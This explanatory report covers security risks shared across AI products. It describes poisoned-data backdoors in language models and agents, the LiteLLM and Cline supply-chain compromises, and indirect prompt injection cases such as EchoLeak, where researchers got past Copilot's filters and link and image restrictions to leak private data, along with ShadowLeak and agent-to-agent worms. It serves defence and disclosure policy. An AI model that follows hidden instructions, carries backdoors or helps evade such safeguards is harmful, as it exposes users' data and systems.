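Fine-tuning gives attackers more ways to tamper with a model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish attackers who alter training examples, change a model's parameters directly, publish a tampered adapter, or submit harmful data through a provider's fine-tuning service. In their tests, defences designed for one stage of the process seldom worked against attacks on another. A shop that carefully checks its own training examples may therefore still have little protection against a tampered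 adapter.

### One failure or a hundred

Suppose 100 applications each have a 1% chance of failing this year. The table compares applications that fail independently with applications that all depend on one component and fail only when it does.

| | Independent failures | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
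| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The shared component looks safer in most years, because each year there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong. An insurer or regulator would learn very little from ten years without a failure, because there is a 90% chance of such a run even when all 100 applications could fail together.

Real products fall between these extremes. If every pair of applications has the same correlation ρ between their failures, the variance of the number of failures is

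variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of applications and p is each one's chance of failing. With 100 applications and a 1% chance, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1 if failures are independent and about 10 if they always happen together. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 3.3.

A hundred failures at once can also do more than a hundred times the harm of one. If one pharmacy's ordering system goes down, customers can use another pharmacy, but not if every pharmacy depends on the same system.

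### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker often wants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so an ordinary benchmark won't reveal the backdoor, and a red team would have to guess the trigger or find it by chance.

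Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses enormous amounts of public text that anyone can contribute to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text, so larger models, which train on more of it, would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a harmless backdoor, which was meant to make the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger.

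One hundred documents did not reliably work for any model, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

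Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

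These results leave open whether 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Souly and colleagues did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It adds that attackers mainly struggle to get their text into the training data, since developers select and filter what they collect.

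That difficulty is smaller when many developers collect data from the same places. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. Poisoned pages in such a dataset could reach every model trained on it, including those from otherwise unconnected companies.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

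*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger survived later training on good answers and on people's preferences. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved like clean ones. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, three of the four kinds of attack tested in that study still had a measurable effect after the later training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, persisted less strongly.

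Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the same could happen with an agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that might occur naturally on a particular company's machines. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the fully trained agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

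| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and usually in none. They also scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability. Testers who tried thousands of ordinary requests would probably have seen nothing wrong.

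The larger models were more vulnerable, but all three are tiny by commercial standards. Li and colleagues found that vulnerability to attacks on fine-tuning did not increase steadily with size, so nobody can safely extrapolate from these three models to the largest. Hu and colleagues also needed roughly 500,000 documents to reach their figure of 0.1%, far more than Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Their attack produced one fixed command, and they don't know whether a subtler behaviour, such as adding a different flaw to each program an agent edits, would last as well.

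Other studies found that later training could weaken or remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training on clean preference data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, in models of three sizes. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its standing instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

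These differences may arise because later training mostly removes behaviour that its examples cover. Safety training directly counters a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it rarely includes examples of how to respond to a particular file path. This can't be the whole explanation, because Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that some backdoors survived safety training aimed at removing bad behaviour.

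Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave an already compromised agent a second, known backdoor, then trained it to stop responding to that one, hoping this would also remove the first. In 115 experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model, adding the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action.

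After the removal step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. The method is promising, although an examination of one repaired model found internal traces of the original trigger. Backdoors were also harder to erase when the attacker had planted several. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger cannot confirm that the repair has worked.

### Forty minutes in March 2026

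LiteLLM is a free software library that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. It can hold the application's account keys for all those providers, which makes it valuable to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Their code was designed to collect passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases, and send them to an outside server.

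The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's release system used Trivy without fixing which version it would accept. They believe a compromised version ran during a scan. All the steps in the release system shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

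Developers who had never heard of LiteLLM could also have received the malicious code if they installed a tool that includes LiteLLM as a component while the malicious version was available. Integrity360, a security company, names CrewAI, DSPy and MLflow among these tools.

LiteLLM's account doesn't include the number of affected users. Integrity360 puts the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month, which would mean about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. This indicates the scale but not the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many of them download an older version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package, were safe because it specified the exact version of every component.

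The company's account doesn't identify who discovered the attack either. *Malicious Code Found in LiteLLM PyPI Release 1.82.8* (ypyl, 2026), a post on a personal website, attributes the discovery to a developer whose installation failed with a memory problem. A user on the Python community's forum asks, in the thread *liteLLM compromised?*, whether an outsider's public warning about the new version is true. Neither source is strong evidence, but both suggest that somebody outside the company raised the alarm. If the malicious code had been better written, it might have remained available for much longer.

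An attacker who controlled a model hub could harm other companies by changing the model files they download. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still assessing whether the intruders had accessed customers' data when it published the disclosure.

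### Separate models with the same mistakes

*Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model of hiring to show that companies can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any single company than the alternative. Companies that evaluate candidates independently make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked, whereas companies that share an algorithm all overlook the same person.

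In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied *systemic exclusion*, in which every system rejects the same person. They suggested that systems built from shared components would tend to produce the same outcomes for the same people.

Models from different companies can still fail in the same way, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

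Shared errors limit the value of using one model to check another. Suppose a company asks two models the same question and sends the answer to an employee only if they disagree. On the Helm questions that both models got wrong, this check would catch 67% of the errors if the models picked their wrong answers at random, but only 40% at the agreement rate Kim and colleagues measured. The same problem affects automated red-teaming. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

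Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with the same basic design. But accurate models also made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two good models that both give the correct answer would then be marked as making the same mistake on the leaderboard. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even people working independently would agree on them more often than by chance.

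Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every employer had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% received none. If all 20 had used one model with the same ranking, 75% would have received none. Some of those rejections would be correct, since some applicants are unsuited to the job and careful human recruiters would also tend to agree about them.

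Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers on that study, have argued elsewhere that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because employers still fill about the same number of jobs and applicants whom the shared algorithm favours can choose the job they like best from several offers. This is a fair point, but a person whom the algorithm always rejects does not benefit.

### The case for a shared supplier

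A shared component can be safer than 100 separate ones because its maker can afford to test it properly. One hundred companies that each spend £10,000 on testing might find only the obvious flaws, while a supplier with £1 million could employ specialists for months. Suppose each separate component has a 1% chance of failing and the shared one has a 0.1% chance. Sharing then reduces the expected number of failed applications from one to 0.1. The companies would be better off with separate components only if a simultaneous failure of all 100 applications cost more than ten times as much as 100 separate failures.

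The supplier can also fix a flaw once for all users. Six days after the attack, LiteLLM released a clean version through a new release system with isolated steps, and users who installed it did not have to redesign anything. But the new version could not recover stolen passwords, so each affected company had to replace its own.

Central checking may work well for poisoned data. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the text first and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model. One careful inspection of a public dataset would help everyone who trains on it. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful about filtering, because a filter has little to detect when there is only a small amount of poison and it reads like ordinary text.

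The economic argument assumes that the supplier spends the money, and customers usually can't see whether it does. It also treats the chance of failure as fixed, although attackers have more reason to target a component that thousands of companies use than one that only the shop uses. The attackers who compromised Trivy used it to get into LiteLLM, which gave them a possible route into the accounts of LiteLLM's users.

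Companies can limit their dependence without building everything themselves. The shop could wait a few days before installing new versions of its library, as LiteLLM now plans to do with the components it uses. This would have avoided the March attack, but it would also delay urgent fixes. The shop could also keep a second model provider in reserve, though this would help in an outage only if the two providers did not rent computers from the same data centre. It would not help if the shop reached both providers through the same compromised library.

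## How applications turn a model's flaw into an action

Suppose a supplier emails a price list to an employee, who asks an AI product to summarise it, and the model follows an instruction that somebody has hidden in the list. A model on its own can only produce text, so the harm depends mainly on what the application lets the model read and do.

### One instruction in three products

The table follows this mistake through three imaginary products that use the same model.

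| | Chatbot that only prints text | Assistant that reads private files | Agent that sends mail and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can reach | The price list and the conversation | The employee's email and files as well | Email, files, outgoing mail and the employee's computer |
| What the hidden instruction can cause | A false price, or a link to a fraudulent site | An answer that includes private data | Private files sent to a stranger, or deleted |
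| What must still happen before anyone suffers harm | The employee believes the answer or clicks the link | The data finds a way out of the application | Nothing |

An attacker can send the same message to many targets for the price of a bulk email. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 2% chance of obeying, the expected number of compromises is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20. If the agents respond independently, the actual number will usually be between 11 and 29, and the chance that none of them obeys is about one in 600 million. The developer can truthfully report that the model resists 98% of these attacks even though the attacker gains control of about 20 agents.

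With 1,000 text-only chatbots, the same template would produce about 20 bad summaries, and each reader could notice the mistake. In the formula for downstream amplification, only c, the consequence of one successful attack, differs between the two cases.

### Instructions and data in one channel

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* and showed that an attacker can target a product without having an account, by leaving text where the model will later read it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

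The attack works because instructions and data reach the model together as text. Developers can label which is which, but the model may still follow instructions contained in a document. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can largely prevent that by checking that the input has the expected form. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that this doesn't work reliably for ordinary language, which has no fixed form.

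The application also gives the model the user's access rights. A stranger who emails an employee cannot open the company's files, but the employee's AI assistant can. If the assistant follows an instruction in the stranger's email, it uses the employee's access rights, so the file system treats the request as authorised.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on applications they built. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar instructions hidden in a web page the user had open. In one session, a researcher posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. The chatbot steered the conversation towards the journalist's name, then offered a link with the name encoded in the address. The hidden instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but they included no techniques for doing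 so. Even a chatbot that can only print text can leak information this way if the user clicks the link.

In another test, an agent saved part of an injected instruction in its long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then it followed the instruction again. Attacks on a code-completion tool were less reliable, and much less effective inside larger programs. These demonstrations used early models and prepared content in the researchers' own applications. They show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

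The underlying problem persists. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One team did so by poisoning an agent's memory. Constantin attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

Agents also read instructions that come with their tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, a security vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Some were *agent skills*, packages that teach an agent how to do a task. Of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions, and none ran code during installation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would have missed these instructions. These figures cover only flagged skills, so they don't show how common such skills are overall.

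Instructions to other people's agents can come from companies as well as criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. The company says it will stop.

### EchoLeak: private files and a way out

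Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored documents, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this private data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

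*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers got past Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot. A filter looked for emails containing instructions to an AI system, so the researchers worded their email as if it were meant for the employee. Copilot could not send email, but it could include a web address in its answer, and the address could carry stolen data. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but did not recognise every way of writing one. The researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically, so nobody had to click. Microsoft also restricted where images could come from, but one of the approved addresses belonged to a Teams service that fetched outside content on request.

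The researchers could work on each barrier separately until they found a way past it, then combine the results. It is therefore misleading to treat the barriers as independent and calculate that three of them, each stopping 90% of attacks, would let only one in 1,000 through.

Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists what could have leaked: the whole chat history, anything Copilot had retrieved from the company's systems, and preloaded details such as the names of users and the organisation. The researchers call the attack "zero-click", but the employee still had to use Copilot. In the demonstration described by SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the victim asks about a subject mentioned in the malicious email, which leads Copilot to retrieve the email. Covering many ordinary office topics in one long email made retrieval more likely.

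Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected and reported no exploitation by real attackers. It was in a good position to check because it ran the service, but outsiders cannot verify its account.

Aim Labs gives conflicting answers about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but the company's FAQ says organisations can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Microsoft may have added the setting when it fixed the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches added such options.

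Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures a particular company's loss, which would depend on what its employees had asked Copilot to retrieve.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw found in February 2024, before EchoLeak. A malicious email led to a link containing private data, but the user had to click it. Willison says in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's article, that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products. He calls the combination of private data, hostile content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

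The phrase is a useful test for data theft, and it separates the text-only chatbot from the other two products. It doesn't cover every harm, because an agent that deletes files or pays a false refund can cause a loss without sending out private data.

The theft of data can also be hard to detect. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a Gmail inbox and send the results to an attacker's web address. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might have found no trace of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

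### Cline: a bug report that could reach the release system

Anyone can report a bug in Cline, an AI coding tool, by opening an "issue" on GitHub. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, an AI agent sorted these reports, and it had broad privileges on the system that ran it. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains how a stranger could have used a bug report to take control of the agent. The sorting system shared a store of temporary files with the system that published test versions of Cline. By tampering with those files, the attacker could then have reached the publishing system and stolen its credentials, which also worked for publishing official versions.

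Khan, a security researcher, confirmed the injection on a copy of the project, according to a note reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He tried to contact Cline, but the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists his last email, sent on 7 February, as ignored. He published his findings two days later, and Cline merged a fix within about half an hour.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was an extra installation step that put OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Fewer machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package several times. Khan had warned that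 the flaw could expose millions of developers through Cline's more popular editor extension, which this attack did not affect.

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. But Cline had removed the sorting agent eight days before the false release, so if the credential came through the agent, the thief must have taken it earlier, and it must have kept working after the repair. That is plausible, since the timeline also records that a suspicious account opened and closed a series of test issues on 31 January, before Khan published anything.

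Cline later revoked the stolen credential. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the company also stopped using long-lived credentials to publish the program, so a future thief would have less to steal. Snyk stresses that each technique in the attack was already well understood. An agent that could only label bug reports would have been just as easy to fool, but the worst result would have been a wrong label.

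### From one agent to the next

One agent's output can become another agent's input. If a compromised email agent sends a message containing the attacker's instruction, the recipient's agent may follow that instruction and forward it. This attack resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, except that what spreads is ordinary text.

Greshake and colleagues used a mock email application to show that a model could pass a malicious instruction on. The agent could read incoming mail, look up addresses, and write and send messages. After reading a malicious email, it forwarded the instruction to people in the address book, and other models might then read it. The demonstration consists of one prompt and one output, with the model's randomness turned off, so it gives no success rate. The mailbox and contacts were invented, and there was no real mail system with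 spam filters or sending limits. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish that a worm would spread through real companies.

Whether an attack grows depends on the average number of new compromises that each compromised agent causes:

R = k × q × p

Each compromised agent compromises an average of R = kqp others, where k is the number of agents that read its messages, q is the chance that the instruction survives copying, and p is the chance that an agent obeys it. With k = 30, q = 1 and p = 2%, R is 0.6. The 20 agents compromised by the original template would lead to 12 more, then about seven, and the total would level off at around 50. With k = 100, R is 2, and the number of new compromises doubles at each step until few vulnerable agents remain. If the agents then summarise messages instead of quoting them, q might fall to 0.4, R would fall to 0.8, and the attack would die out.

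The 2% figure may be too low after the first step. A message from a colleague's agent comes from inside the company, so a safeguard that screens only outside email would let it through. But a single rule requiring approval before agents send email could reduce k almost to zero.

Evidence from outside mock applications is scarce and comes from unusual conditions. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, agents found and used instructions that another agent had left in public. Those agents were all working on the same challenge and had a reason to look for help, unlike an office assistant reading mail.

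### What a test of the model alone misses

Testers who examined only the model behind Copilot might have learned how often it obeyed instructions in an email. They could not have found the overlooked link format, the automatic image loading or the Teams service that aided the attack, because none of these was part of the model. In Cline's case, they would have missed the shared files and the credentials that granted too much access.

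Majumdar and colleagues recommend red-teaming at two levels. At the model level, testers look for a model's limits, unexpected abilities and built-in risks. At the system level, they examine seven stages of a product's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, testers would trace how data moves between components and ask how an attacker could corrupt or intercept it. With Copilot, they would have asked why a stranger's email entered the same prompt as confidential files. Findings at each level should guide testing at the other, so that when testers find a new weakness in the model, they re-examine the products that use it.

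The argument is convincing for EchoLeak and Cline, but Majumdar and colleagues do not measure how many more flaws system-level testing would find. They acknowledge that such testing requires coordination across an organisation, that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI, and that testers still need better tools for tracing a flaw between components. Testing only the finished product would also be a mistake. If a filter blocks every attack the testers try, they may never learn that the model behind it follows instructions from strangers. Another product may use the same model without the filter.

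A system-level exercise also gives testers the same choices a real attacker has. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no real incident in a public database that involved the mathematical attacks common in research. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small part of the remainder and found decades-old evasion tricks.

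Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so their sample would have missed a sophisticated attack that made the detector confidently wrong. They concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never use gradients. Their data also comes from phishing detection before ChatGPT, so it provides little direct evidence about agents.

An attacker who can choose among several routes will take the one that works with the least human effort and computing. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. The winners may have spent extra time thinking, which a ranking by queries alone doesn't measure.

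Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning, and only three gave a cost in money. They want threat models to describe the whole system and the attacker's real objective, and the EchoLeak team's choices fit this advice. Ravia considered altering the email's text so that Copilot's search would match it to many different questions, but a plain email covering many topics was enough.

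### Making a flawed model tolerable

If developers cannot make a model reliably ignore hostile instructions, they can still limit the harm when it follows one. They can restrict the model's permissions, keep untrusted content away from private data, or require a person to approve important actions. Each safeguard makes the product less convenient.

The safeguards would have worked differently in the two cases.

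| Safeguard | EchoLeak | Cline | Cost to usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict permissions | Limited help, since Copilot had to read private files to do its job | An agent that could only label reports could not have reached the release system | People do whatever the agent no longer can |
| Separate untrusted content | Ignoring outside email would have stopped the attack | Impractical, since reading strangers' reports was the agent's job | Answers leave out useful information from outsiders |
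| Ask for approval | No help, unless displaying an image counted as an action | Could have stopped a suspicious command, if somebody checked it | Delays, and approvals given without reading |

Reddy and Gujral accept that separation limits what Copilot can do, because it might ignore relevant information in an outside email. A narrower restriction may remove less functionality. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links. This was less convenient for users, but the assistant could still read the documents it needed.

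Filters can interfere much more with an agent's work. In tests described by Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), an agent using the small model Qwen3-4B completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one kind of attack with the PromptGuard filter in place. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including any information the agent needs. The attack itself may have caused some of the failures. But in earlier tests, another filter, PIGuard, nearly halved the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

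Training the model to resist attacks can preserve more of its usefulness. PIPETTE, a method from the same researchers, rewards an automated attacker for finding new techniques, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. When nobody attacked it, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks after this training, up from 61.86% before. These figures are consistent with 63 and 60 tasks out of 97, so the improvement could be chance, but there was no sign of a loss.

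Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against PIPETTE's agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. But attackers who kept revising their instructions for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks the researchers had chosen as weak spots. An agent that can send money or publish software would therefore need limits outside the model, such as the rules Progent enforces.

Asking users to approve fewer actions could be safer as well as quicker, provided that the developers have correctly identified the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, five of which send data outside the company or spend money. At ten seconds each, approving all 200 would take 33 minutes a day, while approving only those five would take less than one. If users caught 90% of malicious requests, the 20 compromises in the earlier example would lead to about two harmful actions. If constant interruptions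 made users careless and they caught only 30%, there would be about 14.

The online shop's assistant already has a permission limit: it can refund no more than £50 without an employee's approval. If fraudsters submit 1,000 claims with instructions hidden in the photos and the assistant follows the instructions in 2% of them, the shop would lose at most £1,000. Suppose the shop also receives 100 genuine claims a week, eight of them for more than £50. At five minutes per claim, an employee would spend 40 minutes a week reviewing those eight. The shop can adjust the limit as it learns how much fraud it faces, without waiting for its provider to repair the model.

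## Reporting and repairing flaws that many products share

The online shop can lower its refund limit in an afternoon, but that protects only the shop. The provider's other customers use the same model and won't know about its weakness unless somebody tells them. A tester who finds a shared flaw therefore has to work out whom it affects and who can repair it.

### From a finding to a report

Suppose the shop's testers have a message that made the assistant pay a forbidden refund in three out of 20 attempts. To locate the flaw, they can try the same message in a bare test application built on the same model. If it never works there, even after many attempts, the likely cause is the shop's own instructions, which the shop can correct. If it does work, the weakness is probably in the model, and the provider needs to know.

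The testers also have to judge how severe the flaw is, which differs for the shop and the provider. The shop loses at most £50 each time, but a company that uses the same model to process invoices could lose far more. The shop's report will be more useful if it describes what the attacker made the model do as well as what the shop lost.

After finding a flaw, testers notify the provider, the provider repairs the model, somebody retests it, and the testers publish their findings. Poor reports slow this process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers said they also need the version, the product through which the reporter reached the model, and the location, because laws differ between countries. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in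 several versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through their own software and inside other companies' products.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the product's maker, and the two agree on a repair period, often 90 days, after which the finder publishes the details. This gives the maker time to protect users before attackers learn the details, while preventing it from ignoring the report indefinitely. If several makers' products share the vulnerability, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and help them agree on a publication date.

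Security teams track these problems in two catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists classes of weakness, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each known vulnerability in a particular product. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. If two online shops made that mistake in their separate software, they would share a CWE class but have two vulnerabilities, each of which could get its own CVE number. EchoLeak's CVE number likewise refers to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, not to prompt injection in general. Microsoft could repair that flaw without making any other company's assistant safer.

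A CVE number doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyse the vulnerability further. NIST adds details such as severity to the records in its National Vulnerability Database. According to the May issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, NIST has prioritised vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical or federal government software since 15 April 2026. NIST has marked older records in its backlog as "Not Scheduled".

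### Where models fit badly

A software company can usually reproduce a reported bug by running the reporter's example once. But the shop's message works only about 15% of the time, so a provider that tried it ten times would have about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of seeing no refund and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. A report about a model therefore needs to give the number of attempts as well as successes.

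The 90-day period also makes sense only if the developer can finish the repair. Programmers know how to fix an SQL injection vulnerability, but no developer has a comparable fix for jailbreaks or prompt injection. After 90 days, an attack that worked 15% of the time might still work 2% of the time, and the finder and the developer would have to decide whether that counts as repaired.

A CVE number also doesn't suit a jailbreak that works on a dozen models from different developers, because the jailbreak is more specific than a class of weakness but isn't a vulnerability in one product. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest recognised that "vulnerability" can itself be the wrong word. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, along with a process for deciding which reports are valid.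 This would let someone report dangerous advice given to a user in distress. The proposal depends on developers stating what the model is for, which is hard with a general chatbot.

### The ChatGPT extraction case

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that they could make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched text in a nine-terabyte collection of web data. In ordinary tests, the model behind ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing. But an unusual kind of prompt made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling web pages, some of it copied word for word. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200.

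The researchers first noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July, realised on 31 July that the output contained training data, and told OpenAI on 30 August. They published on 28 November, after the standard 90 days. When reporters tried to repeat the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused.

The researchers' blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains why this was only a partial repair. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an exploit is one way of attacking it. OpenAI could block the exploit, which was the unusual prompt, but the vulnerability remained because the model still contained the memorised text and could still stop behaving like a chatbot. Similarly, a website's firewall can reject one malicious database command while the program behind it remains vulnerable to others.

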